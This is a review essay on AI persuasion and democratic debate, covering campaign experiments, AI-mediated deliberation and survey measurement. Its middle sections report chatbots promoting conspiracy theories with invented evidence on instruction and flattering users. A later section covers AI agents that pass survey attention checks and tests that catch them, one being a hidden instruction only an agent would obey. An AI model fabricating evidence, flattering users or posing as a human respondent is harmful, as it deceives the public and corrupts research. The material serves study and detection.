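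Campaigns have had more success when they found persuadable voters by trial and error. Working America ran early experiments to see who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those people. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In their main article, Kalla and Broockman warn that the few successes close to election day could be statistical flukes. They also expected such successes to be rare, because few campaigns could afford the experiments. AI may make such experiments cheaper.

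### Small averages and close races

A very small average effect can still decide a close election. If a campaign contacts 2 million voters and wins over one in 800, it gains 2,500 votes. Averages also hide differences between good and bad messages.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) measured those differences in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, using 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service film, then answered questions, including how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns couldn't leave out adverts that had failed.

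The average advert raised support by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 the figure was 1.2 points in races below the presidential level and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviation of the adverts' true effects was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, so it was common for an advert to be about 50% more or less effective than average. Hewitt and colleagues found no feature, such as a negative tone or an appeal to emotion, that reliably predicted which adverts would do best, so campaigns had to test them. In simulations based on these results, the best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing adverts, and richer campaigns gained the most from doing so.

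AI could therefore help campaigns by supplying more versions to test, even if it is no more persuasive than a human copywriter. The gain might still be small in absolute terms. The *Errata* repeat an estimate that effects in these surveys were about 100 times as large as effects in the field, where people may be half-watching and have weeks to forget. Most experiments on AI persuasion also take place in surveys, so their effects may shrink in the field too. They might shrink less if people choose to talk to the AI, but we can't infer that from television adverts.

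Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that most of their experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, and that effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign. Simon and Altay answer with a much longer experiment, in which about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 adverts each over eight months. The effects were small, but the experiment measured whether people voted, so the adverts may still have changed which candidate they preferred.

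Outcomes other than elections also matter. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections so far, but not subtler ones. A resident who turns against a price cap may keep voting for the same party, but legislators who read the polls will still see less support for the cap, and that may be enough for the feedback loop to operate.

### Whether loss of trust is a separate danger

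Simon takes more seriously the danger that AI could reduce trust in institutions, even without persuading anyone. Governments, parties and news media are adopting AI, perhaps with good intentions, but people in many countries already dislike this and expect it to make these institutions worse. If they come to believe that AI has degraded the news, or that politicians use it to rig elections, they may stop trusting both, even if little of this is true. Simon ranks all these dangers below the threat from elected leaders who ignore the law.

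This argument disputes only one cause of gradual decline. Simon rejects the idea that skilled AI persuaders will lead the public astray, but he also expects that AI could slowly leave democracy more fragile. The two accounts call for different remedies, since limits on campaign chatbots would do little about a newspaper that fills its pages with careless AI summaries.

His worry also weakens the rest of the sceptical case, which relies on people trusting familiar sources. Simon and Altay don't expect a flood of AI content to confuse people, because most people know which few sources they rely on. They accept that flooding is a concern where people are very unsure whom to trust, and more people will be in that position if trust in familiar sources falls. Simon and Altay also note that people already tend to be too sceptical of true news, and falling trust might instead make them harder for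 anyone to persuade. Campaigns would then have little influence, but so would good evidence, and public debate would be worse without anyone manipulating it.

The evidence that AI is reducing trust is much thinner than the evidence that campaign adverts are weak. Simon relies on what people say they expect, not on a measured fall in trust. A small German experiment found that people who had seen deepfakes considered all types of media less credible, even after learning that the deepfakes were fake. But Simon and Altay themselves doubted in 2025 that AI content would cause general distrust. They argued that trust depends on many other things and had been declining for decades. People might also turn back to sources they know. In one study, news coverage of misinformation on social media lowered trust in news found there but raised trust in printed news.

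They also suggested that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections, though probably not by much. If so, warnings about AI persuasion may slightly reduce that trust, and so may Simon's warnings about trust.

Simon doesn't apply his argument to the rules for AI, where distrust could have opposite effects. Voters who distrust AI may demand stricter limits on it, which would weaken the feedback loop, but those who distrust the government may not believe a regulator who says the limits are needed or working.

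## The case that AI could improve public debate

Other researchers agree that AI can change many people's minds but expect this to improve public debate. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 paper by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes possible benefits as well as risks. Chatbots could give voters balanced information, check facts and help opponents understand one another. Some co-authors worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest in this view.

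There is plenty of misunderstanding for AI to correct. Summerfield and colleagues cite a US study in which Republicans thought 32% of Democrats identified as LGBTQ, when the true figure was 6%. Democrats thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. A chatbot could supply the right numbers, but Summerfield and colleagues warn that language models also tend to caricature groups unless people prompt them carefully.

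AI could also make public discussion cheaper and faster. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of a US consultation on who should receive donated kidneys, in which patients, experts and advocates took 20 years to work out a fairer system.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which it is hard to include everyone, hear everyone equally and have people think carefully, all at the same time. An election includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but nobody has to discuss anything. A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that meets to discuss a policy, gives its members time to think and an equal voice, but leaves out almost everyone else. An online forum can hold arguments among many people, but a few organised people can dominate it. Proponents hope that AI could do the work of human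 facilitators cheaply enough for thousands of people to deliberate.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected the data, which reduced the main analyses from 2,190 people to 2,044, but both results held.

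Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature at a time from AI conversations about conspiracy theories to find out why the conversations reduced belief. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect was about as large when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the AI to inform rather than persuade. But it shrank to 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect, because they thought conspiracy theories meet emotional or social needs.

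This experiment could detect only large differences between versions, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People therefore seem to have changed their minds mostly because they read good evidence, as supporters of deliberation would want. Costello and colleagues think humans might do as well if they could supply the same evidence, but no human knows enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

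The method also works on theories that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). The participants already suspected a conspiracy, and talking to a language model lowered that belief compared with an unrelated conversation or a fact sheet. Evidence of an effect on other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later was mixed.

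Researchers disagree about whether AI is less persuasive when people know they are talking to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI also reduced these beliefs when people thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that people's confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when the chatbot was labelled as AI, and by nearly twice as much when it was labelled as human. If that holds for health topics generally, a health agency that is honest about its chatbot would be much less persuasive than a campaigner who passes one off as human.

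### The same method can spread false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about. The researchers chose at random whether the chatbot would argue for the theory or against it. These are the average changes in belief, in points on a 0–100 scale:

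| Chatbot | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception because it usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. As a result, belief fell by 14 points even among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three newer models mostly followed the instruction, and Claude did so in 97% of conversations. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, but most of the models tested did not resist it.

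False beliefs acquired this way were easy to correct, at least straight away. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation exposed the inventions. Outside an experiment, though, people may not receive a correction.

Accurate arguments had a clearer advantage over false ones in changing what people were willing to say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the chatbot argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any model when the chatbot argued for it. The posts were hypothetical, but if people are more careful in public, false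 beliefs might spread less through public debate than we would expect from private conversations with chatbots.

### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

Most policy questions have no agreed answer that researchers could check a change of mind against. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore uses Deliberative Polls as its standard. In a Deliberative Poll, a method Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey the citizens again to see what the public might think if it had time to study the issue.

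The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four US Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the topic with the model and the rest to talk to it about travel. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

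About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the Deliberative Polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or answering the survey twice can't explain the shifts. The six models had very similar effects.

But the conversations with chatbots left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican almost unchanged, whereas the Deliberative Polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this. Talking to a chatbot also doesn't involve meeting anyone from the other party, which may matter.

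The comparison shows that chatbots moved average opinion in roughly the same direction as a process that many people consider fair, but not that they did so by the same means or that the new opinions were better. If the models had learned from the kind of expert sources that organisers use for briefing materials, the same pattern could appear, and the chatbots and the polls could share those sources' slant. A chatbot might also sometimes inform people better than a Deliberative Poll does, in which case a mismatch would be a good sign. Poll results go out of date as a benchmark too. The relevant facts on immigration had changed since the last poll, which is why the researchers left it out.

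Half of the 12 topics were about chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be, so the experiment tested a small part of the feedback loop in which AI products influence what people think about the rules for AI products. The match with the earlier poll is reassuring, but a developer could change a model's influence in its next update. Hewitt and colleagues say that departures from the polls would be especially worrying if they benefited the company that made the model. Repeating the test on each new model could reveal a change in influence if somebody keeps paying for new polls.

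### The Habermas Machine

Other researchers want AI to help people talk to each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it, the system works as follows:

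1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements based on these paragraphs.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predictions as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the most promising drafts and privately write criticisms of the winner.
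5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

To compare the system with humans, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to act as mediator, with a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The margin was modest, the human mediators were not professionals, and this version of the task left out the round of criticism.

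Mediation also brought groups closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a wider gap meant more agreement. The gap grew by about 8 points in groups that used the full system but did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from mediation itself, with AI making it faster. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while a human took several minutes.

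The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 29% in its first statement and 36% in its revised one. Members still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements caused these shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, so participants could have moved closer to agreement without learning more about the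 issues.

### From small groups to thousands of people

A human can mediate between five people, so the Habermas Machine would be most useful in much larger groups, where its developers had not tested it. In their 2025 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten. The system would write a statement for each group, combine the statements ten at a time, and then combine the results. Residents could read the statements from each stage to see what had happened to their group's view. The researchers also warn that a statement meant to satisfy everyone might become too bland to be useful, and that people would struggle to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for invented ones.

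Participants' time would still limit the scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the people represented might learn nothing from the discussion.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, and that written consultations reach more people but involve little real exchange. They think AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussion civil, at a small extra cost per person. They want these systems to preserve people's freedom to reach their own conclusions, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance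 to be heard, and support citizens without replacing them.

Some of the evidence that AI could improve public debate comes from experiments in which the AI offered no opinion. In one, a language model suggested more polite wording to people who disagreed about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and their conversations improved, but their views on the policy did not change. In another, people's positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to explain their reasons, without giving them any new information.

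Enríquez and colleagues say this evidence shows the parts can work in carefully designed settings, "not that they already do so reliably across deployments". They cite research in which AI summaries under-represented minority views, and experiments in which flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. Users in those experiments saw bias only in chatbots that disagreed with them.

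They also prefer AI that finds agreement among things people have already written over AI that writes the agreed statement itself. The Habermas Machine writes the statement, although its users can criticise and vote on the drafts.

### Keeping AI out of formal decisions

According to Enríquez and colleagues, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argued in 2024 that language models should be kept away from formal democratic decisions. They thought the models could still strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

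The Habermas Machine's simulated election depends on predicting what each person would prefer, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. In an informal discussion, a wrong prediction leads to a poor draft that the group can reject, but in a binding decision it would be like miscounting those people's votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, which would help but would also take more of their time.

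The boundary between AI informing a decision and making it can be hard to maintain. A council might ask residents to discuss a new road, have AI summarise the discussion, and then do what the summary recommends. The councillors would formally have made the decision, but what the AI left out of the summary may have determined it.

### Who takes part and who sets the goal

Making it easier to participate does not guarantee that people will participate equally. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Inviting a random sample would not solve this, because sceptics could decline. The problem would be worst in discussions of AI policy, since the people most likely to stay away would be those who most wanted strict rules.

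The experiments on conspiracy theories leave a similar gap. The researchers recruited participants from online survey panels, who had already agreed to spend time on whatever the study involved. Outside a study, few committed believers may choose to talk to a chatbot designed to prove them wrong. In *Just the Facts*, the conversations worked well even on people with little trust in AI, so getting people to start a conversation may be harder than changing their minds during one.

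Whoever builds a mediation system decides what counts as success. The Habermas Machine looks for statements that the whole group will endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several objections to this goal. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. A trade union and an employer, for example, may benefit more from a clear account of where their interests conflict than from a paragraph they can both sign.

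Developers could partly answer this objection by letting participants choose the goal. The same system could search for the clearest statement of a disagreement, or give minorities more weight when it combines the rankings. But someone must still decide which options to offer, and in the best-known case, a company that sells AI made that decision.

Even a fair statement may lack the authority of an agreement that people reached themselves. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people learn from the effort of justifying their views to each other, and that this is part of what makes the resulting agreement binding. Supporters of the Habermas Machine can reply that its users write the opinions, criticise the drafts and choose the winning statement. This gives the users a good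 reason to accept it. Other citizens have a weaker reason because they took no part in the discussion and see only the result, but the same is true of a citizens' assembly with a human chair.

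## Why public debate is hard to measure even without AI

If AI persuasion changes public debate, for better or worse, the change will probably take years. To detect it, researchers would have to compare debate in different years, and they have no agreed way to do this. Scholars disagree about what a citizen's opinion is and what healthy debate looks like. They still disagree about how social media affected politics, which they have studied for much longer than AI persuasion. AI is also making online surveys, one of their main instruments, less reliable.

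### What an opinion is

Most polls rely on people already having an opinion when the pollster asks for it. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) questioned whether they do. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers changed so much that they might almost have been answering at random. Someone's opinion on one issue was also a poor guide to their opinion on another, though it was a better guide among political elites. Converse inferred that many people had no real opinion on some of the questions and answered anyway.

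Another explanation is that the questions were vague, since someone whose view hasn't changed can give two different answers to a vague question. Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps to tell real changes of mind from random answers and vague questions, which produce about as much disagreement after two years as after four. If people gradually change their minds, their answers should differ more after four years.

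The political scientist John Zaller thought that people hold several conflicting ideas about most issues rather than one true opinion, and answer questions from whichever ideas are in mind at that moment. Someone asked about a proposed data centre might sincerely support it on Monday while thinking of jobs, then sincerely oppose it on Thursday while thinking of electricity bills.

The same poll result can mean different things under these theories. Suppose support for the data centre falls by a point after a campaign of AI-written messages. The campaign may have changed some people's beliefs. It may only have reminded them of their bills, in which case the effect could fade once the messages stop. Or people without an opinion may have answered differently this time. Legislators would see the same number in each case, so the feedback loop could operate even if nobody had changed their mind.

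Zaller concluded that democracy works well only if political and intellectual elites compete, because the public's survey answers depend heavily on the arguments those elites supply. If he was right, researchers who want to know whether AI is changing public debate should study politicians and journalists at least as closely as voters.

### Scoring a debate

Even if researchers knew exactly what people thought, they would still need a way to judge how well people argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, developed one of the best-known measures, the Discourse Quality Index. They based it on the ideas of Habermas, the philosopher after whom Google DeepMind named its mediation system. Coders read a debate speech by speech, pick out those that demand some decision, and score each on seven points:

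| What the coders judge | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The speaker complains of an interruption | The speaker can talk freely |
| Level of justification | No reason for the demand | At least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to the interests of particular groups | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
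| Respect for other people's demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Makes no attempt at compromise | Proposes a compromise on the question at hand |

Two of the researchers tested the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in 1998. Working separately, they agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements, but on only 73% of those about how well a speaker had justified a demand. All 56 relevant speeches in the debate got the lowest score for constructive politics. This might mean that the debate was poor, but it might also mean that MPs were doing another part of their job, which is to show voters how the parties differ.

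Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves a lot out. Coders don't judge speakers' sincerity, because they can't observe it. They also ignore humour, tone of voice and the substance of the arguments, and the index doesn't count people who never got the chance to speak.

AI makes some of these gaps more serious. A language model can easily write a letter that gives two complete reasons, appeals to the common good and thanks the other side for its concerns. The letter would score well even if the model had invented its evidence. If one company paid for a thousand such letters and had them sent in the names of ordinary residents, the debate's average score would rise. Researchers would need to know who paid for the letters and whether the named senders meant them to recognise this as astroturfing, but neither affects the score.

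### Lasting groups instead of single discussions

Some political scientists object that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation. Citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls bring strangers together for a short time and ask them to reason about the common good. These critics argue that most politics takes place in parties, unions, churches and movements, whose members have interests to defend and expect to deal with one another again. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, who saw a public as people who recognise that they share a problem and act together to solve it. They want researchers to ask how AI affects the way such groups form, stay together and deal with rival groups.

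One of their examples is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota whose members include white churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some other members supported the ruling. The leaders of the group's different parts had met regularly for years to negotiate over what each wanted. They held the group together, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation. A poll of its members would have shown a deep split over abortion but not their ability to keep working together.

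If these critics are right, AI persuasion could do harm that neither opinion polls nor the Discourse Quality Index would detect. A campaign that sends each voter a different tailored message might win the election but leave its supporters with nothing in common, so they might split at the first serious disagreement. AI could also help a group find what its members agree on. Researchers know little about either effect.

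But counting strong groups would not be enough. The critics themselves point out that civic associations in Germany in the 1920s and early 1930s helped the Nazis rise to power. A measure of healthy public life would also have to show whether groups accept defeat and bargain with their opponents, which is harder to score than the number of reasons in a speech.

### What research on social media could and could not settle

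The internet was an earlier chance to study how a new technology changes public debate. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles published up to September 2021. Heavier use of digital media tended to go with more political participation and knowledge, often in autocracies and new democracies. It also went with lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. But only 24 of the articles had causal evidence. The rest can't show, for example, whether the internet made people distrustful or distrustful people spent more time online.

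Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also had to decide which changes were good for democracy. They counted more participation as beneficial, from sharing a political post to protesting under an oppressive regime. By that standard, an AI tool that helped a million people send a form letter would look like a success, even if officials then had too much mail to read.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a partnership between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, which involved 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For three months, the researchers showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, reducing it from 54% of the feed to 36%. These users saw less uncivil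 language and less material from repeat sources of misinformation, but the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the other experiments. Replacing the usual algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first did not reduce polarisation, and neither did removing reshared posts. Meta also paid some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, but this had no significant effect on polarisation. The researchers concluded that any effect of Facebook on polarisation must be small or take longer than five weeks to build up.

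These results support the sceptics' view that political attitudes are hard to change, but people disagree about how strongly. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group in the newest-first experiment didn't have Facebook's ordinary feed. The experiment's researchers had reported that the algorithm showed people about 41% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed did. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during the emergency period, so the temporary changes could explain much of the 41% difference. Their estimate used a different definition of untrustworthy content and a slightly different period, so it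 doesn't show exactly how much.

Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought Meta had limited the researchers' independence by influencing which questions they asked. He nevertheless called the studies rigorous and transparent.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that the Meta studies may have missed an effect because they removed an influence after it had already changed people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. For example, it made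 them 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after the algorithm is turned off. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they may have differed in some way the researchers couldn't measure. The effect on the combined measure of political opinions was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough to detect an effect of that size, so too few participants probably isn't why the results differ. The platforms were different, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty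 or hostility to the other party, two of the attitudes the Meta studies had emphasised.

If AI works in the same way, an experiment that takes chatbots away from regular users for a month could find no effect even if the chatbots had already changed which sources those users trust. Experiments on individuals also cannot reveal changes that affect both of the groups being compared. If social media changed how newspapers write headlines or how parties choose candidates, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks would still have read the same headlines and voted on the same candidates as people who kept using it.

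### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers now also have to ask whether a survey respondent is human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent, plausible answers. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also handled logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that AI can do easily but most people can't, so a correct answer suggests the respondent is a machine.

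Westwood showed that such an agent was possible, but did not show that many were taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that he had overstated the danger. They argued that a person who asks a chatbot for help with one answer is a very different problem from an agent that joins a survey company's panel, builds up a believable history and takes surveys on its own. One of the co-authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

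The best estimate so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that flagged many agents and very few humans. The most effective test analysed typing, since agents tend to type unusually fast or evenly, or paste in whole answers. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only an AI agent would read and obey. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with most of the others between 9% and 20%.

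Some of those who failed were probably people who had pasted in text or looked up an answer, so these figures are not exact counts of AI agents. A study funded by Prolific got much lower figures with the company's own detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Both studies found that the problem depends heavily on where researchers recruit.

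Zhang and colleagues could build an agent that passed all the tests they tried on it only by giving its designer full knowledge of the tests. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1. That would deter someone who wants to make money from surveys, but it might not deter a campaign that wants to change the result of a poll, since a thousand responses would cost $6,230.

The false answers can also distort what researchers learn about AI itself. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, while those who passed gave 1.04. On Mechanical Turk, the suspect answers made the public look far more tolerant of AI than the people interviewed in person, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed them. However, some of the removed answers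 may have come from real people who use AI to fill in surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

These tests can miss people who use a chatbot for only some of their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, but researchers who study how people argue in their own words can no longer assume that participants wrote their answers themselves.

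Researchers also can't reliably recognise AI writing by reading it. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which AI-written texts were correctly recognised only about 40% of the time. Agencies that receive fake comments face the same problem. Unreliable detection also makes trends hard to measure. Suppose AI writes 10% of the letters to a newspaper and a detector catches 80% of them, so the editor counts 8% as AI-written. A few years later, AI writes 20% of the letters, but newer models write more naturally and the detector catches only 40% of them. The editor still counts 8%, although the true share has doubled.

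### The size of poll needed to detect a small change

Even a perfect survey would need a very large sample to detect a small change. Suppose 50% of the public supports a rule on AI this year and 51% will support it next year. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when none has happened, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each poll interviews a new random sample, the number of people it needs is

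n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% requirement. With 0.50 and 0.51, this gives about 39,200 people in each poll. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a change of about six points. Nyhan and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they planned their experiment. They calculated that 24,480 participants would let them detect an effect of 1.6 points on how people voted.

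A slow change becomes easier to detect as it grows. If support rose by a point every year for ten years, two polls of fewer than 400 people each, one at each end of the decade, would be enough to detect it. But by then the change might already have influenced several laws. Its cause would also be harder to identify, because elections, accidents, new products and perhaps a recession would have happened in the meantime.

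Larger polls don't show why opinion changed. If the two polls of 39,200 found a one-point rise, AI-written campaign messages might have caused it, but so might a popular politician's speech or a news story about a chatbot that harmed a child. Human opinion might not have changed at all. If AI agents supplied 5% of the answers in the second poll, and 70% of those agents supported the rule, the result would rise by one point even if human opinion stayed at 50%. Interviewing more people from the same source would shrink the margin of error without correcting this mistake.

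### Data that would help

Researchers first need a baseline, which means asking the same people the same questions about politics and their use of AI for years. Interviewing some of them in person would help check the online answers. Researchers can no longer record public debate as it was before chatbots, but older surveys and parliamentary transcripts can fill part of the gap. Language models could score thousands of old speeches on a measure such as the Discourse Quality Index. Researchers would have to use the same version of a model for old and new speeches, or they might mistake a change in the model for a change in the debate.

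Researchers also need to know what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms and open them to independent audits, which the European Union's Digital Services Act could make possible if regulators enforce it. For chatbots, researchers would need to know when a company changed its model and how often people discussed politics with it. Companies hold these records, but they would probably have to release totals instead of transcripts because conversations with chatbots can be very private. Gauthier and colleagues showed that researchers can do without a platform's cooperation, but they had fewer participants than the Meta studies and mostly relied on participants to report which feed they had used.

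Staggered roll-outs would help most in establishing cause. A company that planned to add political answers to its chatbot could introduce them in randomly chosen cities a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare the two sets of cities on opinions, trust and the arguments in local newspapers. Because each city would get the feature all at once, the comparison could also capture effects on people who never used the chatbot but talked to neighbours who did. Researchers would also follow people from their first use, which they could not do in the Meta experiments. However, a company might not want to delay a product for a year. The comparison would also miss any effect on national politics, since people in all the cities would hear the same presidential debates.

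## How strong and how lasting AI persuasion is

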